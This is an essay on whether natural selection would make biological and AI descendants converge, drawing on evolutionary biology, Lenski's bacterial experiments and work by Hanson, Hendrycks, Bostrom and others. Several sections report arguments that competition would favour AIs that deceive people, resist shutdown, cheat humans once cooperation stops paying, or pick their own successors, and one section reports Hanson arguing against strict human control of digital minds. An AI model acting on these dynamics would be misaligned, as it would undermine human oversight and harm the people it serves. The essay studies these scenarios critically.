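Jerome Barkow, an anthropologist, suggested that we could guess what intelligent aliens are like from how their species evolved. Aliens whose ancestors competed for mates by showing off might enjoy our art, and aliens whose ancestors fought a rival species might hate other intelligent beings on sight. Hanson objected in *Adapted Aliens* (Cato Unbound, 2014) that this might work for aliens a thousand years ahead of us, but hardly for aliens a million or a billion years ahead. By then selection would have adapted them to their current environment,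 and their origins would explain little. If he is right, the same process could erase the differences between our biological descendants and our artificial ones.

For AI succession, the argument goes like this:

1. Competition continues, because nobody gains enough control over the future to stop it.
2. The competitors differ from one another and pass on their traits.
3. The environment fixes which behaviour succeeds, whether the competitors consist of flesh or silicon.
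4. Biological and artificial descendants face much the same environment.
5. So, given enough time, both kinds of descendant come to behave alike.
6. So it matters less than people suppose which kind we leave the future to.

Even if every step holds, the argument covers only the long run. In scenarios 5 and 6, AIs kill people, and those deaths can't be undone, however the AIs' descendants turn out.

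Barkow rejected the first premise. In Cato Unbound's *Evolution Won't Go Away* (2014), he replied that species don't change over time without selection. Sharks have existed for 450 million years, and he thinks human psychology has changed little, if at all. A species with advanced technology can adapt its environment to itself, so it no longer has to adapt. He expects our heirs in a million years to be healthier and better-looking, but still preoccupied with sex and status. He sees no reason for parents to redesign their children into aliens.

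In *Selection Coming*, Hanson (2014) argued that creatures who control their surroundings still differ in how well they use that control to survive and reproduce. He held that only "very broad and strong coordination" would stop selection, and that weaker measures would just change which traits win. For example, if a world government set up to control change answered to a majority of voters, selection would favour creatures good at winning over voters.

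Hanson's argument requires only a few exceptions, so it can hold even if Barkow is right about most parents. Suppose one family in a hundred redesigns its children, and the redesigned line leaves 10% more descendants in each generation. By the same arithmetic as the earlier example, that line makes up half the population after about 48 generations, even if every other family chose not to redesign its children.

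The third premise extends the argument from living things to machines. *The selfish machine* argues that aliens who evolved by natural selection might well share our selfishness and desire for power, because selection is highly competitive and favours altruism only under specific conditions. *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, an opinion article in Scientific American, argues that evolution would govern machines just as it governs living things, once they could act on their own and redesign themselves. Biology provides the best evidence that the environment can outweigh a lineage's origins.

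### Sharks, eyes and cities

In convergent evolution, separate lineages independently evolve similar traits under similar selection pressures. Sharks and dolphins are the standard example. The shark's ancestors were fish, while the dolphin's include *Pakicetus*, a four-legged land mammal that lived about 50 million years ago. Both now have a smooth, tapering body with a fin on the back. Ichthyosaurs, reptiles that died out long before dolphins existed, had the same features. All three chased prey through water, where a streamlined body reduces drag regardless of the animal's ancestry.

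Kulveit and rosehadshar (2023), in *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment*, describe such cases using the metaphor of a landscape, in which selection pressure pulls a lineage in a "basin" towards an "attractor state". For sharks and dolphins, the basin is a certain way of hunting fish in water, the attractor is their shared body shape, and the pressure comes from hydrodynamics and the need to save energy.

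Selection pushes a lineage towards a particular form only once the lineage has certain features. Kulveit and rosehadshar note that animals without backbones don't develop this streamlined body shape under the same conditions. Size also matters. A bacterium lives in the same sea as a dolphin, but at its scale water behaves more like syrup, so a streamlined body would help it very little. Two beings can therefore live in the same place without sharing an environment in the sense the fourth premise requires. For example, an AI accountant may serve the same clients under the same laws as a human accountant, but unlike the human, it doesn't need oxygen and can copy itself overnight.

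Convergence on one trait also leaves many others unchanged. Dolphins still breathe air and nurse their young. They beat their tails up and down, rather than side to side like sharks, because they inherited a spine that bends like a galloping mammal's. Someone who loved *Pakicetus* for its speed on land would find none of that in a dolphin, but they might be content if they had loved it for how it cared for its young.

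Eyes show how far convergence can go. Humans and octopuses both have camera-like eyes, with a lens that focuses light on a sheet of sensitive cells. Their last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had only simple light-sensitive spots. But the two eyes still differ in ways that reflect their separate histories. In humans, the nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a hole, which creates a blind spot. Octopuses have no blind spot because their nerve fibres leave from the back of the retina.

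Societies also converge. When Spanish soldiers reached the Aztec capital in 1519, they found markets, taxes, nobles, priests and law courts, though the peoples of Europe and the Americas had lived apart for more than 10,000 years. This case is closer to Hanson's subject because it involves the evolution of customs, but it is weak evidence about AI because the people in both societies had the same kind of brain. Ants and termites are a better comparison, since ants descend from wasps and termites from cockroaches, yet both live in colonies with queens, workers and soldiers.

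Resemblance alone doesn't show convergence. Kulveit and rosehadshar point out that many animals have hooves because they inherited them from a common ancestor. To show that selection makes different lineages alike, we need lineages that started out different. Today's AI systems didn't, because they learned from our writing, which is why they answer questionnaires much as secular graduates do. That similarity supports Hanson's claim about inheritance, but it is almost no evidence about whether competition would later keep AIs similar to us.

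### Replaying the tape of life

The palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Simon Conway Morris famously disagreed about how much convergence there is in the history of life. Gould asked what would happen if we could rewind the tape of life, erase everything and let it run again. *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories* quotes his view that any replay would go "down a pathway radically different from the road actually taken".

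Gould's main evidence came from the Cambrian, the period more than 500 million years ago when large animals with a great variety of body plans first appeared. Most of those body plans have vanished, and he saw no sign that the survivors were better. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* explains that, in his view, mass extinctions were like lotteries. If conditions had been slightly different, the small creature *Pikaia* might have died out, and without it there might be no animals with backbones.

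Conway Morris draws the opposite lesson from much of the same evidence. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression* describes his picture of evolution as a drop of water that takes the path of least resistance and inevitably ends up in the ocean. He thinks life on Earth has a limited number of niches, each with a limited number of workable engineering solutions.

Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, supports this with a long list of cases. The frogs of Madagascar and the frogs of Asia have separately split into burrowers, tree-dwellers and inhabitants of fast streams. Madagascar's poisonous mantellid frogs have no counterpart in Asia, but they do have one in tropical America, the poison-arrow frogs. Flight evolved at least twice, and conceivably four times, among the theropods, the group of dinosaurs that includes the birds.

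Gould and Conway Morris are partly talking about different things. Gould doubted that a replay of evolution would ever produce anything like *Homo sapiens*, while Conway Morris argues that it would produce something that flies, something that sees and something that thinks. Both could be right, since flight might evolve many times without producing another sparrow. Conway Morris's argument can comfort someone who hopes only that the universe will contain intelligence, but it offers less to someone who hopes for teasing, lullabies and grief for the dead, which are much more specific outcomes.

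*Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* explains that biologists use the word "contingency" in two ways, which adds to the confusion. It can mean that an unpredictable event sent evolution one way rather than another, or that a later step was possible only because of an earlier one. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* describes how the second kind happens with genes. Some mutations help only in an organism that already carries certain others, so the order matters, and a population that missed the earlier mutations gains nothing from the later one.

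### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Bacteria reproduce fast enough for researchers to replay evolution on a small scale, though nobody can replay the Cambrian. The microbiologist Richard Lenski began one such experiment in 1988 with twelve populations of *E. coli*. As he explains in *What is adaptation by natural selection*, six came from each of two strains that differ only by a harmless marker. The bacteria live on a small amount of glucose. Every day his team moves 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where they multiply about a hundredfold, over six to seven generations, until the glucose runs out. The team also freezes samples every 500 generations, which researchers can later thaw and revive to compete with their own descendants.

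In these contests, fitness is the growth rate of the evolved bacteria divided by that of their rivals in the same flask. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, ran more than 1,100 contests with samples from 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 generations. They used nine populations, because the other three had changed in ways that made the standard test impossible. Average fitness rose in all nine over both intervals. If each population's three measurements had come in random order, the chance of this would have been less than one in ten million.

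The contests also tested whether the bacteria were approaching a limit. One formula, fitted to the first 50,000 generations, has fitness levelling off at about 1.70 times the ancestor's. The other has no ceiling:

w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

Here w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations. The formula gives a fitness of 1.66 at 40,000 generations and 1.72 at 60,000, and would take about 286,000 generations to reach 2. Between 40,000 and 60,000 generations, the formula with a ceiling predicted a fitness gain of 1.3% and the one without predicted 3.9%. The bacteria gained 5.1%. Even in a flask where conditions stay the same, adaptation can continue for tens of thousands of generations without an apparent limit.

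This is strong evidence that selection drives separate populations in the same direction, but the populations did not become identical. Their gains over those 20,000 generations ranged from 2.5% to 7.6%, and Lenski and colleagues found small but lasting differences in fitness, only some of which they could trace to differences in mutation rate. They conclude that adaptation and divergence can both continue for a very long time.

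The populations resemble each other more in what they do than in how they do it. After 20,000 generations, two of Lenski's populations had changed the activity of the same 59 genes in similar ways, according to *Experimental Evolution in Plant-Microbe Systems*. *Bacterial Evolution in High-Osmolarity Environments* describes a separate experiment that kept 115 populations of *E. coli* at 42°C for about 2,000 generations. The bacteria accumulated more than 1,300 mutations in all. Hardly any two populations shared the same mutation, but the mutations clustered strongly in the same genes and groups of genes. Similarly, two lineages of minds might come to keep their promises equally well through quite different mechanisms, and perhaps from quite different motives.

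Fitness in these experiments is also purely relative. *The stagnation paradox* reports that Lenski's evolved bacteria produced fewer cells than their ancestors when each was grown alone. They had become better at beating their rivals without becoming more numerous. So even if competition makes our descendants "better adapted", they won't necessarily be better off.

The fluid in the flasks has always contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. After about 15 years, bacteria in one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to eat it, and their descendants took over that population. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that none of the other eleven populations had evolved this ability after 30 years.

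The ability to use citrate might have needed one extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any flask at any time, or an ordinary mutation that worked only in bacteria with the right history. In 2008 Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested these explanations by using the frozen samples to restart the population from different points in its past. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among another 9 trillion cells grown from 60 bacteria of the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later samples evolved the ability significantly more often. Something had happened in the population by generation 20,000 that made the ability possible, long before it appeared at around generation 31,500.

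Conway Morris accepts this result but calls it "of only parochial relevance". Most other microbes can use citrate, and wild *E. coli* can too if it picks up the right genes on a plasmid, a loop of DNA that bacteria pass to each other. This is a good reason to expect some lineage, somewhere, to eventually find a use for citrate. It is less reassuring about AI succession, because we have one Earth, which is more like a single flask. Eleven of the twelve flasks missed this opportunity for 30 years, and if Earth missed a similar one, we would have little reason to care that it was found elsewhere.

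Further experiments don't settle which pattern is normal. *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress* reports that *E. coli* evolved at high temperatures ended up with different genes and traits depending on their genetic starting point. By contrast, *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* reports that history affected the viruses' genes but not their traits. Biologists now mostly try to predict when evolution will repeat itself, rather than ask whether it does.

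The fifth step of the argument also faces a problem of time. The 31,500 generations before citrate use appeared would take humans nearly 800,000 years. AI systems that copied themselves once a week would take about 600 years. If convergence needs that many generations, AIs might converge on some way of life when our biological descendants had barely begun to converge.

### How fast a difference fades

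Biologists often describe a trait under selection with a simple equation:

dX = a(θ − X)dt + s dW

X is the value of the trait in a lineage, such as average body length or the share of income a population saves. θ (theta) is the optimum, the value that selection favours in the lineage's environment. The letter a is the strength of the pull towards the optimum, and dt is a short stretch of time. In the last term, dW is a random nudge, as likely to be up as down, and s sets how large the nudges are. dX is the resulting change in the trait.

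The pull of selection is proportional to a lineage's distance from the optimum, so a lineage that starts far away moves quickly at first and stays near the optimum once it arrives. Barkow's sharks may have changed so little because selection kept returning them to a shape that already worked, so their stability doesn't show that selection had stopped.

The pull weakens as the lineage gets closer, so the expected distance halves over a fixed period, called the half-life. The half-life is ln 2 divided by a, or about 0.69/a. If it is five generations, a is about 0.14.

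Suppose a biological lineage and an artificial one start 10 units apart. If they share an optimum, the expected gap halves every five generations, so after 20 generations it is 10/16, or 0.625. If the lineage that started higher also has an optimum 4 units higher, only the other 6 units of the gap shrink, and the expected gap after 20 generations is 4 + 6/16, or 4.375. If the trait is not under selection, a is zero and the expected gap stays at 10.

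| Generations | Expected gap, same optimum | Expected gap, optima 4 apart | Expected gap, no selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.625 | 4.375 | 10 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 4.01 | 10 |

These are averages over many imaginary replays, and a single replay can differ from them. If s is 1 and chance affects the two lineages separately, the gap after 20 generations typically differs from the average by about 2.7 units with a pull and 6.3 without one. So even lineages with the same optimum would rarely match exactly.

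Hanson believes that values will move a very long way and that selection will make different descendants alike. The equation also shows that both can happen together. If selection pulls two lineages equally strongly towards the same optimum, the gap between them closes at the same rate whether or not the optimum moves. Both could end up with similar values that would horrify us.

The result changes if one lineage adapts faster. Suppose the optimum moves by half a unit per human generation. A biological lineage with a half-life of five generations would trail it by about 3.6 units, while an AI lineage with a half-life of one generation would trail it by only 0.7. They would settle about 2.9 units apart, and the gap would last as long as the optimum kept moving. Hanson expects faster change and AIs that multiply much faster than people, so this case seems closer to the world he describes than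 the one where the difference disappears.

The equation allows each lineage only one optimum, which fits the shark example better than the citrate flask. Hanson doubts that there is only one. In Lantz's paraphrase, he told Mowshowitz that evolution would make origins irrelevant if the pressures were simple and strong enough to produce a single outcome, but that our world seems to have several stable outcomes. For example, cities stay where they were founded, and people keep using old human and computer languages. He also said that someone reasoning from sunlight and nutrients alone might expect a single best organism to cover the planet, but the actual biosphere is enormously varied.

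Hanson wants selection to have several stable outcomes, because that leaves room for a human legacy. But it weakens his argument that the choice of successor matters little. If selection has only one stable outcome, AIs that learned nothing from us would end up the same as AIs that learned everything from us, and our culture would leave no trace. If origins leave lasting marks instead, AIs can carry on our culture, but it also matters a great deal which AIs we build. So for any particular trait, Hanson can't fully maintain both that AIs will remain recognisably ours and that it hardly matters who comes after us.

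He could still combine them by saying that selection fixes some traits and not others. Perhaps competition will determine how far ahead our descendants plan without affecting their music, just as hydrodynamics determined the dolphin's shape without affecting its milk. It would then matter most whether selection fixes the traits we care about.

### Means, structure and final values

People who write about AI make at least three different claims of convergence, which differ over what will become similar. The best known, instrumental convergence, concerns the means AI systems would use to reach their goals. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, improve their own abilities and keep their goals from being altered. Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 and gave it its usual name.

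Suppose one AI wants to prove theorems and another wants to save coral reefs. Both need computers, electricity and money, and neither can reach its goal if someone switches it off, so at first an observer might have trouble telling them apart. Bostrom argued that AIs with different final goals would seek similar means, but also that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Once the two AIs had what they needed, their behaviour would diverge, with one filling the world with proofs and the other with coral.

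Instrumental convergence doesn't depend on natural selection. A single AI with no rivals and no offspring could work out that it needs electricity. The argument from instrumental convergence therefore holds even if the first two premises of Hanson's argument fail, but it does little to support his conclusion. It predicts similar behaviour only while the successors are still gathering what they need. Their shared goals also make conflict more likely, since two beings that want the same power station have more reason to fight than two that want different things.

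Kulveit and rosehadshar ask whether even this much convergence extends to advanced AI. If selection strongly tended to produce consistent pursuit of goals, we might expect most animals to show it. But to predict what an animal will do, you usually have to know its instincts, habits and limits as well as its goal. The two writers tentatively suggest that acting consistently takes a lot of information processing, and that the benefit often doesn't justify the resources used. Advanced AIs might be capable of this much processing, but it would use up resources for them too.

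Kulveit and rosehadshar's own proposals mostly concern how systems are structured. Multicellular organisms have evolved from single cells at least 11 times. They suggest that this happens for the same reason people in an economy divide up their work, which is that specialists who trade can achieve more than generalists. Groups of AI systems might combine into larger systems under similar pressure. The strength of that pressure depends on how easily the members can coordinate and how hard it is to make one individual more capable. If you can simply build a bigger AI, there is less to gain from a team of specialists.

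Similar selection pressures may also explain why intelligence evolved separately in several social animals, including primates, crows and their relatives, elephants, and whales and dolphins. In most natural environments, the benefits of a bigger brain soon stop justifying the energy it uses. But when the hardest thing to predict is the behaviour of other clever minds, each gain in intelligence puts pressure on the others to catch up. AIs that compete mainly with other AIs could enter the same sort of race. These suggestions are tentative, and they leave open what the resulting minds would want. A hospital and an army, for example, both divide up their work and reward people who can guess what others will do next, but they have different goals.

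Hanson goes further. In Lantz's paraphrase, his "most confident prediction" is that our descendants will be adaptive to their circumstances. Whatever survives a long competition will count as adapted to it, so the prediction rules something out only when combined with a view about which circumstances our descendants will face. Hanson combines the two when he dismisses the paperclip maximizer as a cartoonish extreme because he can't imagine an environment that would favour it. This is a claim about final values, and it conflicts with Bostrom's view if competition lasts. Minds that want only paperclips may be possible, but they would lose ground to minds that put the same effort into spreading themselves.

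In *Adapted Aliens*, Hanson expects advanced beings to be well adapted "in both means and ends", so that what they want for its own sake also helps them survive and compete. He argues in *On Evolved Values* that selection gave humans a mix of desires, such as for food, sex and status, which together led our ancestors to leave descendants. These desires work well only in surroundings like the ones that produced them. A taste for sweetness, for example, becomes a poor guide to food once sucralose is invented. A creature that knows it wants descendants can work out what to do even when its world changes quickly. Hanson concludes that, with enough further evolution, our descendants, whether biological or artificial, will know "that they simply value more descendants".

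Hanson calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows. It supports the sixth step of the argument in a way many people would find bleak. If biological and artificial descendants both end up valuing nothing except more descendants, the choice between them matters less, because both futures have lost most of what we value. Bostrom takes this danger seriously in *The Future of Human Evolution*, which explores how unguided evolution might keep producing complex, intelligent organisation while gradually eliminating every form of being we care about.

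Hanson now expects evolved values to look less foreign to us than he once predicted. In *More On Evolved Values*, on Overcoming Bias, he compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose job is to make a good impression on others. An evolved agent may know at some level that it just wants long-term influence, while the values it declares, and perhaps consciously believes in, serve to show which allies it supports. Agents with different allies need to declare different values, so selection would maintain some variety. On this account, the agents resemble humans only in the values they profess. They would drop a professed value once it stopped winning them allies, unless others were watching closely enough to accuse them of hypocrisy.

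A reader of that post raises a problem for both versions. The reader argues that nobody wants reproduction in general, since you would not be happy with a million children if they were mindless frogs. You have to value something else first, and that decides which beings count as yours. A human lineage and an AI lineage could therefore converge completely on wanting more descendants and still have conflicting goals, as two royal families do when each wants its own child on the throne.

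## What behaviour selection would favour among AI systems

Competition could push different AI lineages toward similar behaviour, which might not be pleasant. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs Over Humans* (2023) that competition among companies and armed forces would favour AI systems that deceive people, gather power and spread at our expense. Other writers accept that AI systems evolve but expect evolution to produce obedient machines, tireless workers with no inner life, or a healthier civilisation than ours.

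### Selfish agents

Hendrycks imagines companies giving AI agents similar jobs under different rules. One company orders its agent never to break the law, and a less scrupulous one orders its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent may rarely break the law, but it can do everything the first can, plus a few profitable things the first can't, so it earns more on average. Its owner runs more copies of it and competitors imitate it, so the looser rule spreads.

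AI systems meet all three conditions for natural selection, because they differ, new versions resemble old ones, and companies copy some more than others. Hendrycks interprets inheritance broadly enough to include models trained from scratch, since developers reuse the designs, data and methods that worked before, which makes the new model resemble the old one.

He relies on the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. If copies faithfully resemble their originals, it reads:

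change in average z = cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of copies an agent leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance, cov(w, z), measures how strongly the trait is associated with leaving more copies. Suppose half the agents follow the looser rule (z = 1) and leave 1.2 copies each, while the other half follow the stricter rule (z = 0) and leave one copy each. The covariance is 0.05 and the average number of copies is 1.1, so the looser rule's share rises from 50% to about 54.5% in one generation. The equation doesn't show why one kind of agent leaves more copies.

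Hendrycks calls an agent selfish if its behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, whatever it intends. Male lions, for example, kill cubs fathered by other males, because a lioness without cubs mates again sooner. These killings account for about a quarter of cub deaths. The lions don't need to understand inheritance to behave this way. Similarly, a company might have two AI agents, one that is easy to replace and one that its payroll depends on. When the company cuts costs, it drops the one that is easy to replace. After many such decisions, AIs that are hard to switch off become more common, even though nobody designed them to want to survive.

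Hendrycks says that an AI that takes over someone's job is often behaving selfishly, so this definition of selfishness covers both payroll software and a machine that plots against its owners. Evidence that selection produces software that replaces workers is only weak evidence that it will produce machines that plot against their owners.

### Why cooperation might leave humans out

Evolution has also produced helpful behaviour. Vampire bats, for example, feed blood to members of their group that found none that night. Hendrycks reviews the main explanations for such behaviour and thinks most of them would lead AIs to help one another rather than humans.

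Animals and people often help those who can return the favour. Suppose an AI can gain 3 each round by trading with a person, or cheat once to gain 5 and then gain only 1 a round alone. If the chance of another round is always p, trading gains 3/(1 − p) on average and cheating gains 5 + p/(1 − p), so trading gains more when p is above 0.5. If the person becomes less useful and trading gains only 1.2 a round, p has to exceed 0.95. Once trading gains no more per round than the AI could gain alone, cheating is better whatever the chance of another round. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Hendrycks expects reciprocity to protect us only while AIs can benefit from us. A good reputation among humans would lose its value in the same way.

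Animals also help their relatives. Under the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping spreads if rb > c, where b is the benefit to the relative, c is the cost to the helper and r is how closely related they are. For full siblings r is a half, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. Hendrycks points out that humans are more closely related to cows than to AIs, and expects kin selection to make AIs favour one another.

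Hanson could reply that AIs are our cultural kin, but shared culture doesn't raise relatedness (r) if nearly all AIs have it, because r measures how much more likely a relative is to carry a trait than an average member of the population. If nearly all AIs carry our languages and mathematics, sharing these with an AI makes us no closer to it than any other AI is.

Groups whose members cooperate can also beat groups whose members don't. For humans to benefit from this, mixed groups of humans and AIs would have to beat groups made up only of AIs. Competition between groups can also make their members vicious towards outsiders, as it has in chimpanzees.

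Hendrycks argues that very intelligent AIs would work out that harming people is wrong, and refrain from it, only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and the AIs choose to act on them. An AI that decided to maximise pleasure might favour succession on principle, concluding that it should replace us with beings that get more pleasure from the same energy.

Hendrycks has more hope for well-designed rewards, an artificial conscience, and institutions in which people and cooperative AIs work together against cheats. He therefore doesn't think selfish AI is inevitable, but he expects it if nobody counteracts the competitive pressure.

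### Dogs, cats and going feral

In *The selfish machine*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry explains his and his colleague Simon Friederich's reply to Hendrycks. They accept that AI systems meet the three conditions, but point out that dogs do too. Most dogs are friendly because people put down those that attack humans or keep them from breeding. The Price equation applies equally to a wolf that outfights its rivals and a spaniel that pleases its owner. Boudry and Friederich argue that selfishness comes from blind selection, in which no one chooses who reproduces.

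Biologists call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems qualify more fully, because people decide which ones to train, release and copy. Developers also borrow ideas from competitors and make large, deliberate changes, whereas natural selection typically works through small variations passed down separate lines of descent. Boudry and Friederich think these differences further weaken the comparison with wild animals.

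They also argue that ruthless competition between companies need not produce ruthless products. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines they consider dangerous. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power also became safer, largely because the public feared radiation. They add that even hostile governments don't want weapons that ignore orders.

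The airline example works because unsafe planes endanger the airline's own customers. A company that uses an AI agent to cheat someone else may be very satisfied with the agent. Nuclear power also became safe under heavy regulation, so it is better evidence for regulating AI than for leaving safety to the market.

Breeders can also select only for what they can see. Boudry quotes Darwin's remark that man can act only on "external and visible characters", while nature acts on the whole machinery of life. Hendrycks tells the story of a dog in Paris that received a steak in 1908 for rescuing a child from the Seine, and then rescued several more before people noticed that it was pushing them in. People fully controlled the reward, but they gave it for rescues when they wanted fewer drowning children. Developers could make the same mistake by rewarding answers that look honest.

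Breeding leaves some of an animal's old instincts in place. Cattle still fight for their lives at slaughter after thousands of years of domestication. Boudry thinks AI could avoid this problem, because AI systems needn't have a survival instinct to begin with. But language models learn from text by people who fear death, so they may already start with something of one.

Even successful breeding could end in replacement. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* imagines people breeding dogs until they are superintelligent. The dogs might keep the affection bred into them but find that "ideal owner-shaped companions" suit it better than people do. They might then build a utopia for themselves and these companions, and ignore, alter or kill actual humans. The piece adds that breeders would have plenty of time to notice and correct this if they stopped often enough to check.

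Domestication would end if AI systems began to reproduce without human supervision and compete for survival, which Boudry and Friederich call "going feral". They agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs would then be a grave danger. As an extreme example, Boudry cites the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined a walled park where millions of robots fight for control of a factory that builds copies of the winners.

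The change could also come gradually, as AIs take over building AIs. Boudry grants that some AI systems already improve themselves without direct human supervision. But people still decide which systems to develop and release, so by his test AI remains domesticated.

But that decision can become a formality. If AIs design a new model, test it and write the report that recommends its release, the person who signs the report knows little about the model except what AIs have said. AIs would then be choosing their own successors. This wouldn't be blind selection either, because the AIs would have their own standards, but the results would depend on those standards.

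### Output with nobody to enjoy it

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes a bad outcome that requires neither deception nor escape. Much of what people enjoy, such as music, dancing, jokes and sport, may have evolved partly as a display. Dancing well, for example, shows health and coordination, which are hard to fake. If employers and allies could inspect an artificial mind directly, it would gain nothing by dancing. Minds that only wanted to work would earn more and could afford more copies of themselves.

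Bostrom also considers how competition could change individual minds. A brain emulation that needs to do its accounts could rent a specialised arithmetic program instead of using its own slow methods. It could later do the same for language, planning and other skills. Each replacement would make it more productive, and competitors that refused would fall behind. A unified mind like ours may not be the most efficient way to organise this work. If consciousness depends on that kind of organisation, it could disappear without anyone deciding to give it up.

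Nobody knows whether consciousness depends on it, and Bostrom presents this only as a possibility. The economic half of the argument is easier to check. Suppose two equally rich groups of minds can each grow 10% a year if they reinvest everything. One does so, while the other spends a tenth of its potential growth on play and grows 9%. The playful group has about 29% of the combined wealth after 100 years and about 1% after 500, a decline that figures for total output would not show.

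The playful group has also grown enormously by then, so the universe contains far more play than before. Bostrom's argument becomes bleak once every star has an owner, because one group can then expand only by taking resources from another, and the 1% may not last.

Selection would work against play only if play also served no useful purpose. Tired human workers do better after a holiday, and artificial minds might too if they resembled us. But they would then get only as much rest as improved their work, and someone would have a strong reason to look for a design that needed less.

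### Hanson's case for stronger selection

Hanson thinks humanity's present trouble is too little selection. *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* focuses mainly on shared norms and marks of status. A person can try a new phone alone, but it is hard to try a new idea of marriage or success when everyone they know keeps the old one. Such norms therefore improve mainly when cultures with better ones grow and cultures with worse ones shrink.

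He argues that this process has broken down over the last few centuries. There are fewer distinct cultures, and selection among them is much weaker. Norms also change faster within each culture, and most random changes to something that works make it worse. Hanson regards falling birth rates as one result. He expects the world's population to shrink, and innovation to slow to a stop after a bit more progress than half a century would have brought at earlier rates. He calls this account of cultural decline plausible but not obvious.

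If nothing changes, Hanson expects small, insular groups with many children, such as the Amish and the Haredim, to replace today's dominant culture within a few centuries. These groups have long doubled about every 20 years, and at that rate a group grows 32-fold in a century.

Falling wages among digital minds could restore selection sooner. If a digital mind costs $1 an hour to run and earns $20, its owner can make money by running another. People can copy minds much faster than the economy can grow, so workers soon outnumber the well-paid jobs and wages fall towards $1. Hanson expects this if regulation allows it. A culture of digital minds that wasted much effort would then be unable to cover its running costs, and could fail through poverty, disease or war as easily as human cultures did several centuries ago.

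Hanson is less sure that digital minds would fix the other two problems. Easy communication would push them towards a single world culture, although different groups might create some variety by handling the transition differently. He sees no reason to expect slower drift within each culture. His solution therefore depends almost entirely on selection, and on letting digital minds form their own cultures. He argues that keeping them under strict human control would amount to slavery and would tie them to our declining culture.

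One reader asks whether poverty and disease would be easy to prevent in a virtual world. Hanson's mechanism can work without disease, because a mind that can't pay for its hardware stops running. But it would stop working if a government guaranteed everyone's running costs, which people who cared about digital minds might well want.

Hanson's cure, stronger selection, would also produce almost exactly the conditions that worry Bostrom. At subsistence wages, a mind that spends a tenth of its time on music can't pay its bills. Hanson calls present culture maladaptive, but a couple who have one child and a pleasant life may be doing badly only in the sense that their way of life won't spread. To show that stronger selection would be an improvement, he needs to show that people would welcome what it selects.

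Hanson's account of culture also creates a difficulty for his argument about convergence, which depends on biological and artificial descendants facing much the same selection pressures. If human culture is drifting under weak selection while digital minds compete to survive, humans and digital minds will diverge for as long as this lasts. Hanson could answer that the Amish show selection returning among humans too. But the Amish succeed by having many children and keeping them in the community, which would not obviously help a digital mind that can copy itself whenever it can afford the hardware.

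### Can competition produce kindness?

Competition has at least once produced beings that we value. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge argues that human values are largely a product of competition. Affection gives animals allies, curiosity helps them discover useful things, and anger deters cheating. Even envy may help, by stopping any one member of a group from becoming powerful enough to ignore the rest. Societies turn such feelings into ideas they can teach, like charity and justice. If these values are good solutions to problems that all competing agents face, AIs might develop them independently, just as dolphins evolved fins like those of sharks.

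Millidge also doubts that harsh competition makes everything the same. Plankton compete intensely in water that is much the same everywhere, yet they are hugely varied. When one species becomes very common, anything that can exploit it does well, which reduces the common species' advantage. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection.

He doesn't claim that kindness evolves everywhere. The table lists his six conditions for human-like values and some ways AI systems might fail to meet them, most of which are also his.

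| Condition | How it supports human-like values | How AIs might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | A coalition can restrain any one member | One AI might be stronger than all the others combined |
| Gains from trade | Dealing pays better than fighting | AIs that each want only one thing have less to trade |
| A need to prevent cheating | Groups develop honesty and fairness | AIs that can read one another's minds might be unable to cheat |
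| Memory and reputation | Cheats lose future partners | AIs that merge and split may have no lasting identity |
| Good communication | Agents can reach agreements | Settlements around different stars would wait years for replies |
| Limited computing power | Agents rely on rules such as "don't steal" | An AI might work out exactly when stealing pays |

The last row weakens Millidge's case the most. People with a rule against stealing often keep to it even when they could get away with theft, and we admire them for it. An AI that calculated the best moment to steal might never find one and would then behave just as well, but its good behaviour would depend on the calculation.

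In *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, an online discussion of the talk, one reader argues that cooperation based on habit or calculation can end quickly, and that this isn't a problem only for superintelligence. The reader gives the example of their childhood habit of asking their parents for lifts, which they dropped almost at once when it stopped being useful. They say real friendship means valuing the friend for their own sake. Another reader notes that corporations have reputations and keep agreements, but that a world containing only corporations would be dead.

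Other readers point out that AIs could be excellent friends to one another and still exclude humans. Human history, Millidge's best example of competition producing good values, suggests as much, since people developed kindness mostly among others of similar strength and have treated weaker species badly.

In a July 2025 talk, Carlsmith considered the opposite possibility, that good values might be a handicap. He thinks human workers clearly won't be able to compete with advanced AI in the long run, but human values might, because one agent's work can serve another's values. For example, a security guard protects your children because you care about them. AIs might similarly do all the work in service of human values.

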